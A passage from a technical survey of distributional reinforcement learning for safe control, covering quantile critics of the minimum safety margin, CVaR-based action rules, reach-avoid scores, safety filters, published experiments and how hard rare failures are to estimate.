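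A quantile critic can't store a full distribution, so after each step it keeps only n equally weighted values, the quantiles at levels (2i − 1)/(2n) for i = 1, …, n. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves that this projection never increases the W∞ distance between two distributions, but it can greatly increase the W₁ distance. For example, if one distribution puts 51% on 0 and 49% on 1, and another puts 49% on 0 and 51% on 1, their W₁ distance is 0.02. With n = 1, the projection keeps only their medians, 0 and 1, and the distance becomes 1.

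So the shrinking version followed by the projection is still a contraction in W∞ and has a single fixed point (once a rule settles which quantile to take when several qualify). No such argument works for the stopping version, which can get stuck. For example, if a state keeps a margin of 1 forever, γ = 0.99, and all 200 quantiles start at −5, then without projection the probability of −5 falls by 1% of its current value at every step and tends to zero. With projection, it stops falling at 24.5%, when 49 of the 200 quantiles are at −5. The next step lowers their total probability to 24.255%, but the 49th quantile is at level 24.25%, so it stays at −5 and the projection restores the full 24.5%. The estimated 5% CVaR of this safe state therefore remains at −5 forever.

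The stopping version suits a critic that stores the probability that M falls below each threshold in a fixed grid. Researchers often prefer quantiles to such grids because, as *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes, quantiles need no assumption about the range of outcomes. That advantage is smaller here because the engineer chose ℓ, and M always lies between its lowest and highest values, whereas a sum of rewards may have an unknown range. A threshold grid with the stopping version therefore seems a reasonable alternative, though the closest published method uses quantiles.

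### The learning algorithm

Dabney and colleagues introduced quantile critics for summed rewards in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017). Replacing the sum with a minimum gives a quantile critic of the minimum safety margin.

1. Choose n levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2n). For each state and action, the network outputs n numbers θ₁(x, u), …, θₙ(x, u), one for each level.
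2. Take a recorded transition from x to x′ under the action u, and draw the next action u′ from the policy.
3. Compute n targets, yⱼ = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), θⱼ(x′, u′) }. Without a discount, this is simply min{ℓ(x), θⱼ(x′, u′)}. If x′ is the last state of the run, use ℓ(x′) in place of θⱼ.
4. Compare every θᵢ(x, u) with every target under the pinball loss, which is τᵢ(y − θᵢ) if the target y is at or above θᵢ, and (1 − τᵢ)(θᵢ − y) if it is below.
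5. Change the network's weights to reduce the average loss, and repeat with other transitions.

The pinball loss trains each output to estimate the quantile at its own level τ. For τ = 5%, a target above the estimate raises it with weight 0.05, and a target below lowers it with weight 0.95. These effects balance when 5% of the targets are below the estimate.

In step 3, the θⱼ come from a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights slowly follow those of the critic being trained. Otherwise, every change to the critic would immediately change the targets it is trained to match.

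The critic's CVaR at α is the average of its lowest αn outputs. In the two-outcome example, where M is −10 in 1% of runs and +1 otherwise, a perfect critic with 100 quantiles outputs −10 at its lowest level, 0.5%, and +1 at the other 99. The five lowest outputs average (−10 + 4)/5 = −1.2, the exact 5% CVaR. With 20 quantiles, the lowest level is 2.5%, so every output is +1 and none reflects the failure.

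In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train a critic of almost exactly this kind in simulation, for a cart that balances a pole and for a drone. They use costs, so their target has a maximum, and they take the cost at the next state instead of the current one. They train several critics on the same batches with different random initial weights, each with its own slow copy.

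They first considered a reward for being near a balanced position, so that the critic would in effect learn how many steps the system needs to return there. That number jumps to infinity once failure is unavoidable, but a neural network is a continuous function and smooths over the jump, so it can predict a recovery where none is possible. They therefore added a critic based on a signed distance to failure, which changes gradually. For their critic of summed safety rewards, they describe a risk test that averages all quantiles up to a chosen level, such as 10%, and compares the average with a threshold. For a cost, the worst outcomes are in the highest quantiles, so the test has to average those instead.

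### Does the learning converge?

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues aimed at an empirical demonstration, because theoretical results would have needed strong assumptions. The relevant theory comes from summed rewards. Rowland and colleagues analyse the version that stores the quantiles in a table and updates each one after every transition. In the notation used here, with a step size η, the update is

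θᵢ(x) ← θᵢ(x) + η ( τᵢ − the fraction of targets below θᵢ(x) )

The estimates provably converge with probability 1 to fixed points of the recursion followed by projection, provided the step sizes add up to infinity and shrink faster than 1/log k, where k is the number of updates. The rewards need only a finite mean, because no single update can move an estimate by more than η.

The first part of their proof shows that the projected recursion is a contraction in W∞, and this carries over to the shrinking version for margins. The second part shows that the random updates follow that recursion in the long run. This probably carries over too, because the updates have the same form and the targets still rise with θ at a rate of at most γ. But the published theorem covers only sums learned with tables, not margins or neural networks.

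The quantile estimates need not converge to a single point. Suppose a critic has five quantiles, so its lowest level is 10%, and M is −10 in exactly 10% of runs and +1 in the rest. Any value between −10 and +1 is then a valid 10% quantile, and the updates don't favor one over another. Rowland and colleagues give a small example with rewards in which the estimates wander at random over such a set.

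*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) treats whether the limit is unique as a secondary question, because its error analysis applies to each possible limit separately. Uniqueness matters more for a safety critic, because the interval from −10 to +1 contains zero, so the sign of the estimate is arbitrary if the limit is not unique. The failure probability is unlikely to equal one of the levels exactly, but if it is close to one, the pull towards the correct value is very weak.

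Extreme quantiles are also slow to learn when failures have large negative margins. In the two-outcome example, suppose the estimate of the 0.5% quantile starts at +1 and η = 0.01. Each update moves it by 0.01 × (0.005 − 0.01) = −0.00005 on average, so it needs about 220,000 updates to reach −10. A failure at −1,000 would not produce a larger update than one at −10, because the update uses only the sign of the error. Neural-network optimisers rescale their steps and may be faster.

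Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, give convergence rates for the tabular method. With n quantiles and a suitably tuned step size that falls as one over the number of updates T, the largest error in any quantile is of order √(n/T), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore requires about twice as many updates for the same accuracy. They also find that an extreme quantile is pulled only weakly toward its correct value but has less noisy updates, so its estimate fluctuates less than a worst-case analysis would suggest.

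These rates assume that the rewards have a smooth, positive probability density over their whole range, which ensures that an error in a quantile always produces a noticeable correction. Margins do not satisfy this assumption, because the margin ℓ(x) is a fixed number at each state and taking a minimum concentrates probability at exactly that number. There may also be a range with no probability between the safe outcomes and the failed ones, where an estimate gets no correction.

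### Adding a target

For reach-avoid tasks, let h(x) be the target margin, which is zero or more inside the target and negative outside it. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) take, for each moment of a run, the smaller of the target margin at that moment and the lowest safety margin up to then. The run's score is the largest of these values. If zero counts as success, the score is zero or more exactly when the run reaches the target without having failed.

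The score Z obeys a recursion much like that for M:

Z(x) =ᵈ min{ ℓ(x), max{ h(x), Z(x′) } }

The value of a run is the better of its present score relative to the target and the value of continuing, capped at the present safety margin. This calculation still never reverses the order of two runs, so it commutes with quantiles, and the learning algorithm needs only a new formula for its training target.

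A scalar recursion can now overestimate or underestimate the mean. If Z(x′) is ±1 with equal odds, ℓ = 0.2 and h = −2, averaging first gives 0 instead of −0.4, as before. With ℓ = 2 and h = −0.2, averaging first again gives 0, but the true mean is 0.4 because the maximum raises the bad outcome from −1 to −0.2.

Each threshold of Z corresponds to a reach-avoid probability:

P(Z(x) ≥ z) = 0 if ℓ(x) < z; 1 if ℓ(x) ≥ z and h(x) ≥ z; and otherwise E[ P(Z(x′) ≥ z) ]

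At z = 0, this is the probability of reaching the target safely, which Fontanari and colleagues learn. For a positive z, the system must get deeper into the target and stay farther from failure. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a set of states from which some policy succeeds with probability at least p. These are the states from which some policy keeps the (1 − p)-quantile of Z at or above zero.

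The CVaR of Z is harder to interpret than that of M. Suppose a drone comes within 0.2 metres of its landing pad, misses it, and then crashes with a safety margin of −4. Its score is −0.2, because the near miss was its best moment. A drone that hovers safely 0.2 metres from the pad gets the same score. The sign is correct in both cases, so failure probabilities are unaffected, but the CVaR of Z doesn't measure how bad the crashes are. An engineer who wants to measure that needs a separate critic for M.

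Discounting also works differently in reach-avoid tasks. Hsu and colleagues' discounted equation uses min{ℓ(x), h(x)} as the score of a run that ends now, so a run that ends before reaching the target counts as a failure, which biases the value toward caution. The distributional versions share this bias to different degrees. Suppose success is certain in k steps, the target margin h is −1 until arrival and +1 on arrival, and the safety margin ℓ is always above 1. With γ = 0.99, the shrinking version gives −1 + 2γᵏ, which is positive up to 68 steps from the target. The stopping version gives a success probability of γᵏ, so its 5% quantile is negative from six steps away, and its 1% quantile from two steps away. A smaller α therefore increases the stopping version's error in a reach-avoid task, whereas it partly compensated for the discount when the task was safety alone.

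Hirsch and colleagues also show that neither task is a special case of the other, and that the ordinary reach-avoid score cannot express a pure safety task. Their generalised score adds a separate value for the state at the final time. If the target margin is minus infinity and this final value is at least as high as the final safety margin, the score becomes M. For runs of fixed length, the same training program can therefore learn either distribution by using a different value at the last step.

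A quantile critic trained on a reach-avoid task doesn't necessarily learn any of these scores. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) train a critic for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles, and its quantiles describe a summed cost based on the distance to the goal. They also use samples to estimate the distribution of a separate cost for safety violations, and add a penalty based on the CVaR of that cost to the training loss. This penalises violations, but the critic does not learn the low quantiles of M, which show how close the robot comes to an obstacle in its worst runs.

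## What happens when a policy acts on the learned tail?

A quantile critic predicts how a given policy will fare. To control a system, the learner also needs a rule that turns the predicted quantiles of M into actions. Researchers use four such rules:

- Greedy choice computes the CVaR of M at the same level α for every action, in every state, and takes the action with the highest value.
- Nested choice scores an action by the CVaR, over the possible next states, of the best score available there.
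- Threshold choice carries a threshold s and the running minimum through the run, and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below s.
- A filter lets a task policy act freely and hands control to a safety policy when a low quantile of M, or its CVaR, turns negative.

Nested choice optimises nested CVaR, and threshold choice optimises static CVaR if s is the right threshold. A filter lets the task policy optimise its task and checks safety at each step. Greedy choice is the easiest to program, but in general it optimises neither static nor nested CVaR.

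### Greedy choice at a fixed level

To become greedy about risk, a program that already learns quantiles only needs to average the lowest few, instead of all of them, when it compares actions. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, trace this rule to Dabney and colleagues and to *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019). They prove that the rule can fall short of both the best static CVaR and the best nested CVaR, even when the best policy depends only on the current state.

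The rewards in their counterexamples depend only on how the run ends, so the argument also applies to margins. Suppose a drone can take a short route, which fails with M = −1 only if two gusts hit it. Each gust independently has a 20% chance of hitting, so 4% of runs fail and the rest have M = +1. A long route gives M = 0.1 in every run. At α = 10%, the short route has a static CVaR of 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, slightly better than the long route's 0.1.

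In one version of the problem, the controller picks the route before either gust. In the other, it picks only after the first gust occurs, and if that gust does not occur, M is +1 regardless.

| When the controller chooses | Greedy choice | Best for nested CVaR | Best for static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either gust | Short route | Long route | Short route |
| After the first gust | Long route | Long route | Short route |

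Greedy choice combines features of static and nested risk. The critic's predictions cover the whole remaining run, as in static risk, so before take-off it correctly predicts a 4% failure rate. But each decision applies the 10% level afresh, as in nested risk. After the first gust, the short route fails 20% of the time and its CVaR is −1, so the controller rejects it. The planner in the earlier A/B example took the sure loss for the same reason.

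Nested risk at least gives a consistent objective. It is usually more cautious than static risk, but Lim and Malik point out that it can also be too optimistic. Suppose 9% of runs fail at the first step and 9% of the rest fail at the second. Failed runs have M = −0.1, and the survivors have M = 10. At α = 10%, the CVaR at the second step is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.91. At the first step it is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.001. The nested CVaR is therefore positive, although 17% of runs fail and the static CVaR is −0.1. A positive static CVaR would limit total failures to 10%, whereas a positive nested CVaR applies that limit separately at each step.

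With summed rewards, greedy choice can lose far more than it does in the drone example. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, let a controller choose twice between −5 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. At α = 10%, greedy choice takes −5 both times, for a total of −10. Gambling twice gives 200 in 81% of runs, 90 in 18% and −20 in 1%, so the worst tenth averages 79. (The paper prints 7.9, which leaves out the division by α.)

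This example works because a gain at one step makes up for a loss at the other, which cannot happen with a minimum. If the same numbers are safety margins, gambling twice brings M down to −10 in 19% of runs, and taking −5 both times is the best plan. Greedy choice can probably go wrong in fewer ways with margins than with sums, but it still goes wrong in the drone example.

### Does greedy learning converge?

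Zhou and colleagues also prove that the greedy update is not a contraction in general, even if we compare two guesses only by their CVaRs. The exceptions are the mean and measures that depend on it linearly. Without a contraction, nothing guarantees that a critic will converge if it is not given the number of remaining steps.

In runs of fixed length, the values do settle if the critic has a separate table for each step, because exact updates from the last step backwards finish after N rounds. But they are the values of the greedy policy, which takes the wrong route after the first gust. More training cannot correct this, because the critic's predictions for that policy are already accurate.

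Keramati and colleagues prove convergence for their own update, which shifts probability towards good outcomes to encourage exploration. But their proof covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy with values in a table, not a policy that changes in response to those values.

### Carrying a threshold through the run

The exact dynamic program for static CVaR chooses actions using s and the running minimum m, and a quantile critic can supply the numbers that this rule needs. If θ₁, …, θₙ are the predicted quantiles of the minimum margin after an action, the expected shortfall for that action is approximately

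(1/n) Σ (s − min{m, θᵢ})₊

and the controller takes the action with the lowest value. Lim and Malik's algorithm applies the same idea to summed rewards. It picks the first action by its CVaR and sets s to the α-quantile for that action. After each step it subtracts the reward from s and divides by the discount, so that s always shows how much the rest of the run still has to earn. With a minimum margin, s stays fixed and m changes instead.

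With s = +1, the drone makes the correct late choice. After the first gust, the expected shortfall is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on the short route and 0.9 on the long route.

Later actions depend on s and m, so the distribution of M from a given state does too. Lim and Malik store only one distribution for each state and action, and they prove that this is enough to carry out the best policy if that policy is unique and needs only the present state. Otherwise the critic needs more input. For margins, the smaller of s and m is enough as the extra input, because a run's shortfall grows only if its margin falls below that number.

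The controller also needs the right s. Lim and Malik describe a procedure, based on Bäuerle and Ott's work, that finds the best policy for the current s, resets s to the α-quantile under that policy, and repeats. This procedure can stop before it finds the policy with the best CVaR. If the drone's controller begins with s = 0.1, the long route is best after the first gust because it has no shortfall. The 10% quantile under that policy is again 0.1, so the procedure stops with a CVaR of 0.1, although 0.2 is possible. Searching the whole range of s avoids this problem.

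Lim and Malik's own update raises a similar doubt. They show that, under certain conditions, the distribution of the best policy is a fixed point of the update, so a learner that has found it will stay there. They leave open whether a learner will reach it from any first guess, though theirs did on the simple problems whose solutions they knew.

Two later papers address convergence for sums. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reformulates static CVaR exactly, so that the learning signal is spread over the run instead of arriving only at the end, as it does in the older formulation. It proves global convergence without a carefully chosen first guess, and convergence of a Q-learning version, but its experiments use tables instead of neural networks. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) adjusts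 the parameters of the whole policy along the gradient of the static CVaR of the total cost, instead of choosing actions state by state.

For the minimum margin, a convergent method follows more directly, because with s fixed, the enlarged problem is to minimise an ordinary expected penalty. The standard convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning therefore applies as long as the enlarged state takes finitely many values and the learner keeps trying every action in each of them, but the theorem doesn't cover Q-learning with neural networks.

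*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) uses a closely related policy for systems without disturbances. The system has to reach a target safely at the lowest total cost, such as energy. The policy's inputs are the physical state, a flag for whether the run has already failed, and the remaining cost budget. The flag is the sign of a running minimum, and the budget works like Lim and Malik's moving threshold. The method trains one policy for all budgets, then looks up the smallest budget with which the policy still reaches the target. In the paper's simulations, this cut costs by up to 57% compared with existing methods, at similar rates of reaching the target.

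### What a filter promises

A filter's critic predicts M for a run in which the task policy takes one action and the safety policy takes all later ones. If the α-quantile of M is zero or more, the safety policy can still keep at least a fraction 1 − α of runs safe after that action.

We can conclude little from this about a whole run in which the task policy acts many times. Suppose every task action has a 5% chance of leading to a state beyond rescue and otherwise leaves the system perfectly safe. A filter with α = 5% permits all of these actions, and the risks build up over the run as they do under Samuelson and Yang's step-by-step constraints. A much smaller α would keep the total risk down, but the critic would then have to estimate a much more extreme quantile.

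### What three experiments learned

The experiments below all combine quantiles or reachability with learned control, but their critics predict different things.

| Experiment | What the critic predicts | Source of randomness | Repeats | Check of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | Quantiles of the largest discounted cost, and of the discounted sum of safety rewards | Sampled actions, goals and starting states | Cart: 12 runs with 4 safety policies. Drone: 9 runs with 3 | None reported |
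| Enwerem and colleagues | Quantiles of a summed cost based on the distance to the goal | Lidar noise, drift and random layouts | 100 test episodes over 5 evaluation seeds | Violation-cost CVaR on synthetic data only |
| *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* | One number, a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability | 10% Gaussian noise on actions in two of the five main tasks | Multiple runs, number not stated | Probabilities on a small grid world |

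Only Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues learn the distribution of an extreme value along the run. With the sign turned round, the quantiles of their reachability critics describe the minimum margin from the next state onward under the safety policy, apart from the discount, which is the shrinking kind. Their other critics describe a discounted sum of rewards, with a reward of 1 at every step that the system spends near balance. If the system stays near balance once it gets there, a sum Z corresponds to

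T = log((1 − γ) Z) / log γ

steps until it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a sum of 50 means about 69 steps. The researchers convert every quantile in this way and obtain a distribution of recovery times.

Only the filter uses the tail. The safety policy learns from the mean of all the quantiles, so when two policies have the same mean, training doesn't favour the one with the better tail. Each critic has 25 quantiles for each quantity, and the filter averages the worst 10%, which is only two or three numbers per critic. The most extreme level is 2%, which is too coarse to register a failure that happens 1% of the time.

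### How well the filter worked

In the main version of the filter, the safety policy takes over if the tail average of the margin falls below 0.1, where 1 is the middle of the permitted range and 0 is its edge. It also takes over if the tail average of the recovery time exceeds a limit, which was 70 steps for the cart that balances a pole. In that task, the task policy got control back once the tail average of the recovery time for its own action fell below 30 steps.

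The filter greatly reduced failures during learning compared with the baseline, a standard learner with no protection against failure. Its worst run on the cart had 27 failures in 500,000 steps, its worst run on the drone had 7 in a million, and some runs had none. With the filter, the cart reached its goal in about 70% of attempts, compared with 98% for the baseline, partly because the filter kept the cart away from goals near the edge. On the drone, success rates were almost the same as the baseline's but varied more between runs.

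Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also varied how they used the reachability critics. On the cart, using them in both the safety policy's training and the filter gave the fewest failures and the most goals reached. On the drone, using them only in the filter gave at most 7 failures, compared with 10 when they were also used in training, but the drone reached fewer goals.

A filter based on the margin alone failed catastrophically on the cart, possibly because of the shape of the cost. The run ends as soon as the system crosses the edge, so M is never far below zero, even when failure is certain. If the margin stays at 1 until a failure k steps ahead, the discounted value is 1 − γᵏ, which for γ = 0.99 is below 0.1 only when the failure is at most ten steps away. In practice the margin shrinks as the system approaches the edge, which gives an earlier warning. But a pole that swings fast through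 the upright position can have a good margin and still be impossible to save, and the recovery time is better suited to detecting that.

With the 70/30 limits, every failure on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control, so the filter had detected the danger but switched too late. The switching rule may have contributed, because while the task policy has control, the algorithm computes the risk of the action the safety policy would take, not the risk of the task policy's own action. Setting both limits to 30 steps eliminated failures in all the cart runs, but the cart then reached very few goals.

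The researchers attribute the failures mostly to insufficient training of the safety policy. In one failed run they examined closely, the critics disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that the policy had rarely visited those states during training. One of the four safety policies for the cart had no failures in its three runs, while the worst had more than 25. Because the result depends so much on the safety policy's training, the 12 runs are closer to four independent tests than to 12.

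### Why a result on total cost does not carry over

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* notes that risk-sensitive methods typically measure the risk of accumulated returns. An early example in safe reinforcement learning is worst-case soft actor-critic (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), which learns a distribution of the accumulated safety cost and limits its CVaR. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues cite it as a forerunner.

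Limiting the tail of a total differs from limiting the tail of M. Suppose two controllers for the stormwater pond each let it overflow in 5% of storms. In those storms, the first lets the water stand 0.02 feet above the rim for 100 steps, and the second lets it rise 2 feet above the rim for one step. The overflow depth summed over the steps is 2 in both cases, so the CVaR of this total at 5% is also 2. The CVaR of M at the same level is −0.02 for the first controller and −2 for the second. If the second controller lowered its peak to 1.9 feet, it would have the better total, although its worst overflow would still be 95 times as deep as the first's.

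When costs are never negative and there is no discount, a limit on the total also limits the peak, because the deepest violation cannot exceed the total. A CVaR of 2 for the total therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 2 for the peak depth. This bound is exact for a run with a single violation, but it can be loose by a factor as large as the number of steps.

Common choices of cost remove even this guarantee. If the cost is 1 for every step in a failed state, the total does not measure how deep the violation is. If the cost is measured in feet of overflow, with a discount of 0.99, a 2-foot overflow at step 300 adds only about 0.1 to the total. If the cost also includes progress towards a goal, progress can cancel a violation.

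### A tail penalty on violation costs

Enwerem and colleagues work with total costs of this kind. Their robot's course has ten obstacles and ten restricted areas, and each violation adds a random cost between 0 and 1. The robot chooses actions by the mean of its quantiles, so the low quantiles play no direct part in control. They use the CVaR only in the training loss, as a penalty computed from the violation costs in a batch of stored transitions.

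The penalty in this loss, as the paper prints it, doesn't seem able to affect learning. It is computed from stored violation costs that don't depend on the network's current weights, so its gradient is zero. The paper's contraction theorem doesn't resolve this, because it concerns an update that subtracts the CVaR of the next violation cost from the current cost, while the algorithm trains its quantiles towards an ordinary sum.

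The results are also weaker evidence of safety than the abstract suggests. Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 448 goals with the CVaR penalty, 329 with a penalty on the expected violation cost and 239 with no penalty (plain quantile learning). The average violation costs were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, so by this measure the CVaR method was no safer than plain quantile learning. The five seeds apply to the evaluation, and the paper doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each network, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gap in goals.

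### A probability instead of a tail

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* keeps the total cost separate from the safety requirement. The policy must minimize the cost while keeping the probability of reaching the target without failing at or above p. After a change of sign and scale, the critic's value is 1 in the target and −1 in the failure set. Elsewhere it is γ times the expected value at the next state, except that a shaping function stops it from falling too low. The paper proves that wherever this value is positive, it is a lower bound on the true reach-avoid probability.

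The bound can be much too low, for two reasons. The first is the discount. With γ = 0.999, a run guaranteed to succeed after 500 steps has a value of only 0.61. To correct for this, the algorithm divides the value by an estimate of the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. Training uses the corrected value, which the paper states is no longer a certified bound.

The second reason is that failures count as −1 instead of 0. If the next step leads to the target with probability 75% and to failure with probability 25%, the value is γ × (0.75 − 0.25), and dividing by γ gives 0.5. Meeting a requirement of p = 0.5 therefore takes a 75% success rate in this case. The paper attributes success rates above p to its method of combining gradients, but counting failures as −1 probably also contributes.

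In experiments with p = 0.5 and noisy actions, the policy reached the target safely in about 94% of runs with a simulated one-legged hopper and 80% with a two-legged runner. With a simpler critic, which had no shaping function and counted failures as 0, the success rates were 32% and 44% after the same amount of training, because the critic learned nothing until a run happened to reach the target. With p = 0, the hopper barely moved. Raising p above about 0.8 increased the cost sharply but improved the success rate only slightly.

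One of the baselines, CPPO, limits the CVaR of the total cost. It did badly, with extremely low success rates on some tasks, and the paper concludes that such constraints are too conservative when every step has a cost. But the researchers set the baselines' cost limit to the average cost that their own method had achieved. For any policy whose cost varies, the average over the highest-cost runs exceeds the overall average, so a CVaR method needs a lower average cost than the new method to meet the same limit. In the noisy tasks, the new method's own CVaR would probably have exceeded the limit. The result is therefore no evidence against using CVaR for the minimum margin, which none of the baselines did.

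The paper checks its probability estimates on FrozenLake, a small grid world where the true reach-avoid probability is known. Dividing by the average of γᵀ brought the estimates much closer to the true values. The check used the simpler critic, which counts failures as 0, so it doesn't show how far the estimates in the main experiments fall below the true probabilities.

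## How well can the tail be estimated when failures are rare?

A well-designed system seldom fails, so the data its critic learns from contain few failures. To see how much this matters, take the earlier two-outcome policy and make its failures ten times rarer. M is then +1 with probability 0.999 and −10 with probability 0.001. The worst 1% of runs consists of the 0.1% that fail and another 0.9% that do not, so the 1% CVaR is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. For any failure probability p up to 1%, the same calculation gives

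CVaR of M at 1% = 1 − 1,100p

If this is the only policy available and r = 0, the starting state is in the safe set only when p is at most 0.091%, so a p of 0.1% is slightly too high.

### The resolution of a quantile critic

The lowest of n midpoint levels is 1/(2n), which is 0.5% for a critic with 100 quantiles. The true 0.5% quantile is +1, so a perfectly trained critic outputs +1 at every level, as it would for a policy that never fails. More data would not make the state look less safe.

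| Number of quantiles | Lowest level | Outputs in the worst 1% | Estimated 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.56% | less than one | +1 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1 | +1 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 2 | +1 |
| 600 | 0.083% | 6 | −0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 10 | −0.1 |
| 1,400 | 0.036% | 14 | +0.21 |

A critic with 200 quantiles is no better here than one with 32, but it would be if failures were more common. With a failure probability of 1%, its two lowest outputs are both −10, which gives the correct CVaR of −10, while the critic with 32 quantiles still outputs +1. These figures are calculated by assuming perfect critics. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that compares the two sizes on failures this rare.

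Adding quantiles does not always improve the estimate. Each of a critic's n quantiles represents 1/n of the runs, so a critic with 1,400 quantiles can only represent failure probabilities in multiples of 0.071%. It rounds a failure probability of 0.1% down to 0.071%, so the state passes.

Some critics take the level as an input and draw it at random during training, so they have no fixed lowest level. But only one draw in 1,000 falls below 0.1%, and the output has to jump from −10 to +1 at that level, which a network tends to smooth out. If the CVaR is then estimated by averaging the outputs at 32 random levels between 0 and 1%, there is a 3.4% chance that none falls below 0.1% and the estimate is +1. Evenly spaced levels within the worst 1% avoid this without requiring more data. A critic with fixed levels can also place half of them in the worst 1%, provided that it weights each output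 by the share of runs it represents.

Rounding can hide a much larger risk when the critic learns from its own estimates at the next state. Suppose each of 100 steps carries an independent 0.1% chance of a margin of −10, so that about 9.5% of runs fail. At the last step, a critic with 100 quantiles rounds the 0.1% down to zero. At each earlier step, it combines another 0.1% with a prediction that contains no failures and rounds down again, so all 100 outputs are still +1 at the start of the run. They would also be +1 over 1,000 steps, although 63% of runs would fail. Targets that follow the recorded run for ten steps before using the critic's estimate would reveal the problem, because the failure probability over ten steps is 1%.

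### How many runs the estimate needs

An engineer can avoid the resolution limit by recording whole runs and averaging the lowest minimum margins. In 1,000 runs, the worst 1% is ten runs, and the estimate depends on how many of those ten failed.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Probability | Estimated 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +1 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 18% | −1.2 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −2.3 or lower |

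For K independent runs, with the threshold s at the α-quantile, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

standard deviation of (s − M)₊ / (α √K)

Here s is +1, and the shortfall is 11 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so the shortfall's standard deviation is about 0.348. With α = 1% and 1,000 runs, the standard error is 1.1, eleven times the size of the CVaR itself. Reducing it to 0.05, half the distance between the CVaR and zero, takes about 480,000 runs. So many runs are needed because the CVaR changes sign when the failure probability drops from 0.1% to 0.09%.

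If the failure probability stays at 0.1% and α falls from 10% to 1%, the standard error grows tenfold and the number of runs needed grows a hundredfold. If failures become rarer in proportion to α, so that they still make up a tenth of the tail, the number of runs grows only in proportion to 1/α. The same precision at α = 0.1% then requires 4.8 million runs.

A batch with no failures is the most misleading, because every run has the same margin and the formula gives a standard error of zero. A confidence bound on the failure rate from fresh test runs would still be wide. The problem is worse when an engineer is choosing between policies. If the engineer tests ten equally risky policies with 1,000 runs each, there is a 99% chance that at least one shows no failures, and the engineer then picks that policy even though it is no safer than the others.

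### What bootstrapping adds

In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means that a critic learns from its own estimate at the next state. This can use data more efficiently than learning from whole runs. Suppose that we have 1,000 runs from the start of interest, that 1% of runs reach a dangerous state B, and that 10% of those fail. If the data also include 1,000 visits to B from many different starts, the critic can estimate the 10% from all of those visits and needs the runs from the start of interest only to estimate the 1%. The standard error of the CVaR estimate then falls from 1.1 to about 0.36.

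The critic gets this benefit only if it trains on the failures. Most algorithms train on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. A buffer of one million transitions from 100-step runs holds 10,000 runs, of which about ten failed. If each failure shows up in a single transition, about one in 390 batches of 256 transitions contains a failure.

The information then spreads back to earlier states one step per update, through a target network that changes slowly. Even at the state where the 0.1% chance of failure arises, the lowest output of a critic with 1,000 quantiles takes 2.2 million updates to move from +1 to −10 at a step size of 0.01, ten times as many as for the 1% failure rate considered earlier.

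A neural network also shares what it learns between similar states. Suppose one of ten similar states fails with probability 0.1%, the other nine never fail, and the network cannot tell them apart. It learns a failure probability of 0.01% and a CVaR of 0.89 for all ten, so the dangerous state looks almost as good as a state that never fails.

A cautious policy stops producing the failures needed to train its critic, and new safe transitions gradually push the old failures out of the buffer. The critic's low quantiles can then drift upwards until the policy takes risks again. An engineer can keep old failures in a protected part of the buffer, but the critic will overestimate their frequency unless the training loss gives them a lower weight. The old failures also came from an earlier policy, which may have failed in ways that the current one does not.

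### Evidence on calibration

A critic is calibrated at the 1% level if 1% of runs end below its predicted 1% quantile. None of the experiments described so far tested this for the minimum margin. The closest evidence concerns accumulated safety costs. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, compared a critic that assumes a Gaussian distribution with one that learns quantiles. They found that the Gaussian critic may underestimate the cost, while the quantile critic leads to more conservative behaviour. This does not establish that the quantile critic is calibrated, because a conservative critic can still be badly calibrated.

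The rare-failure example shows how a Gaussian can go wrong even with the exact mean (0.989) and standard deviation (0.348).

| Risk level α | True CVaR | CVaR of the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | −10 | −0.18 |

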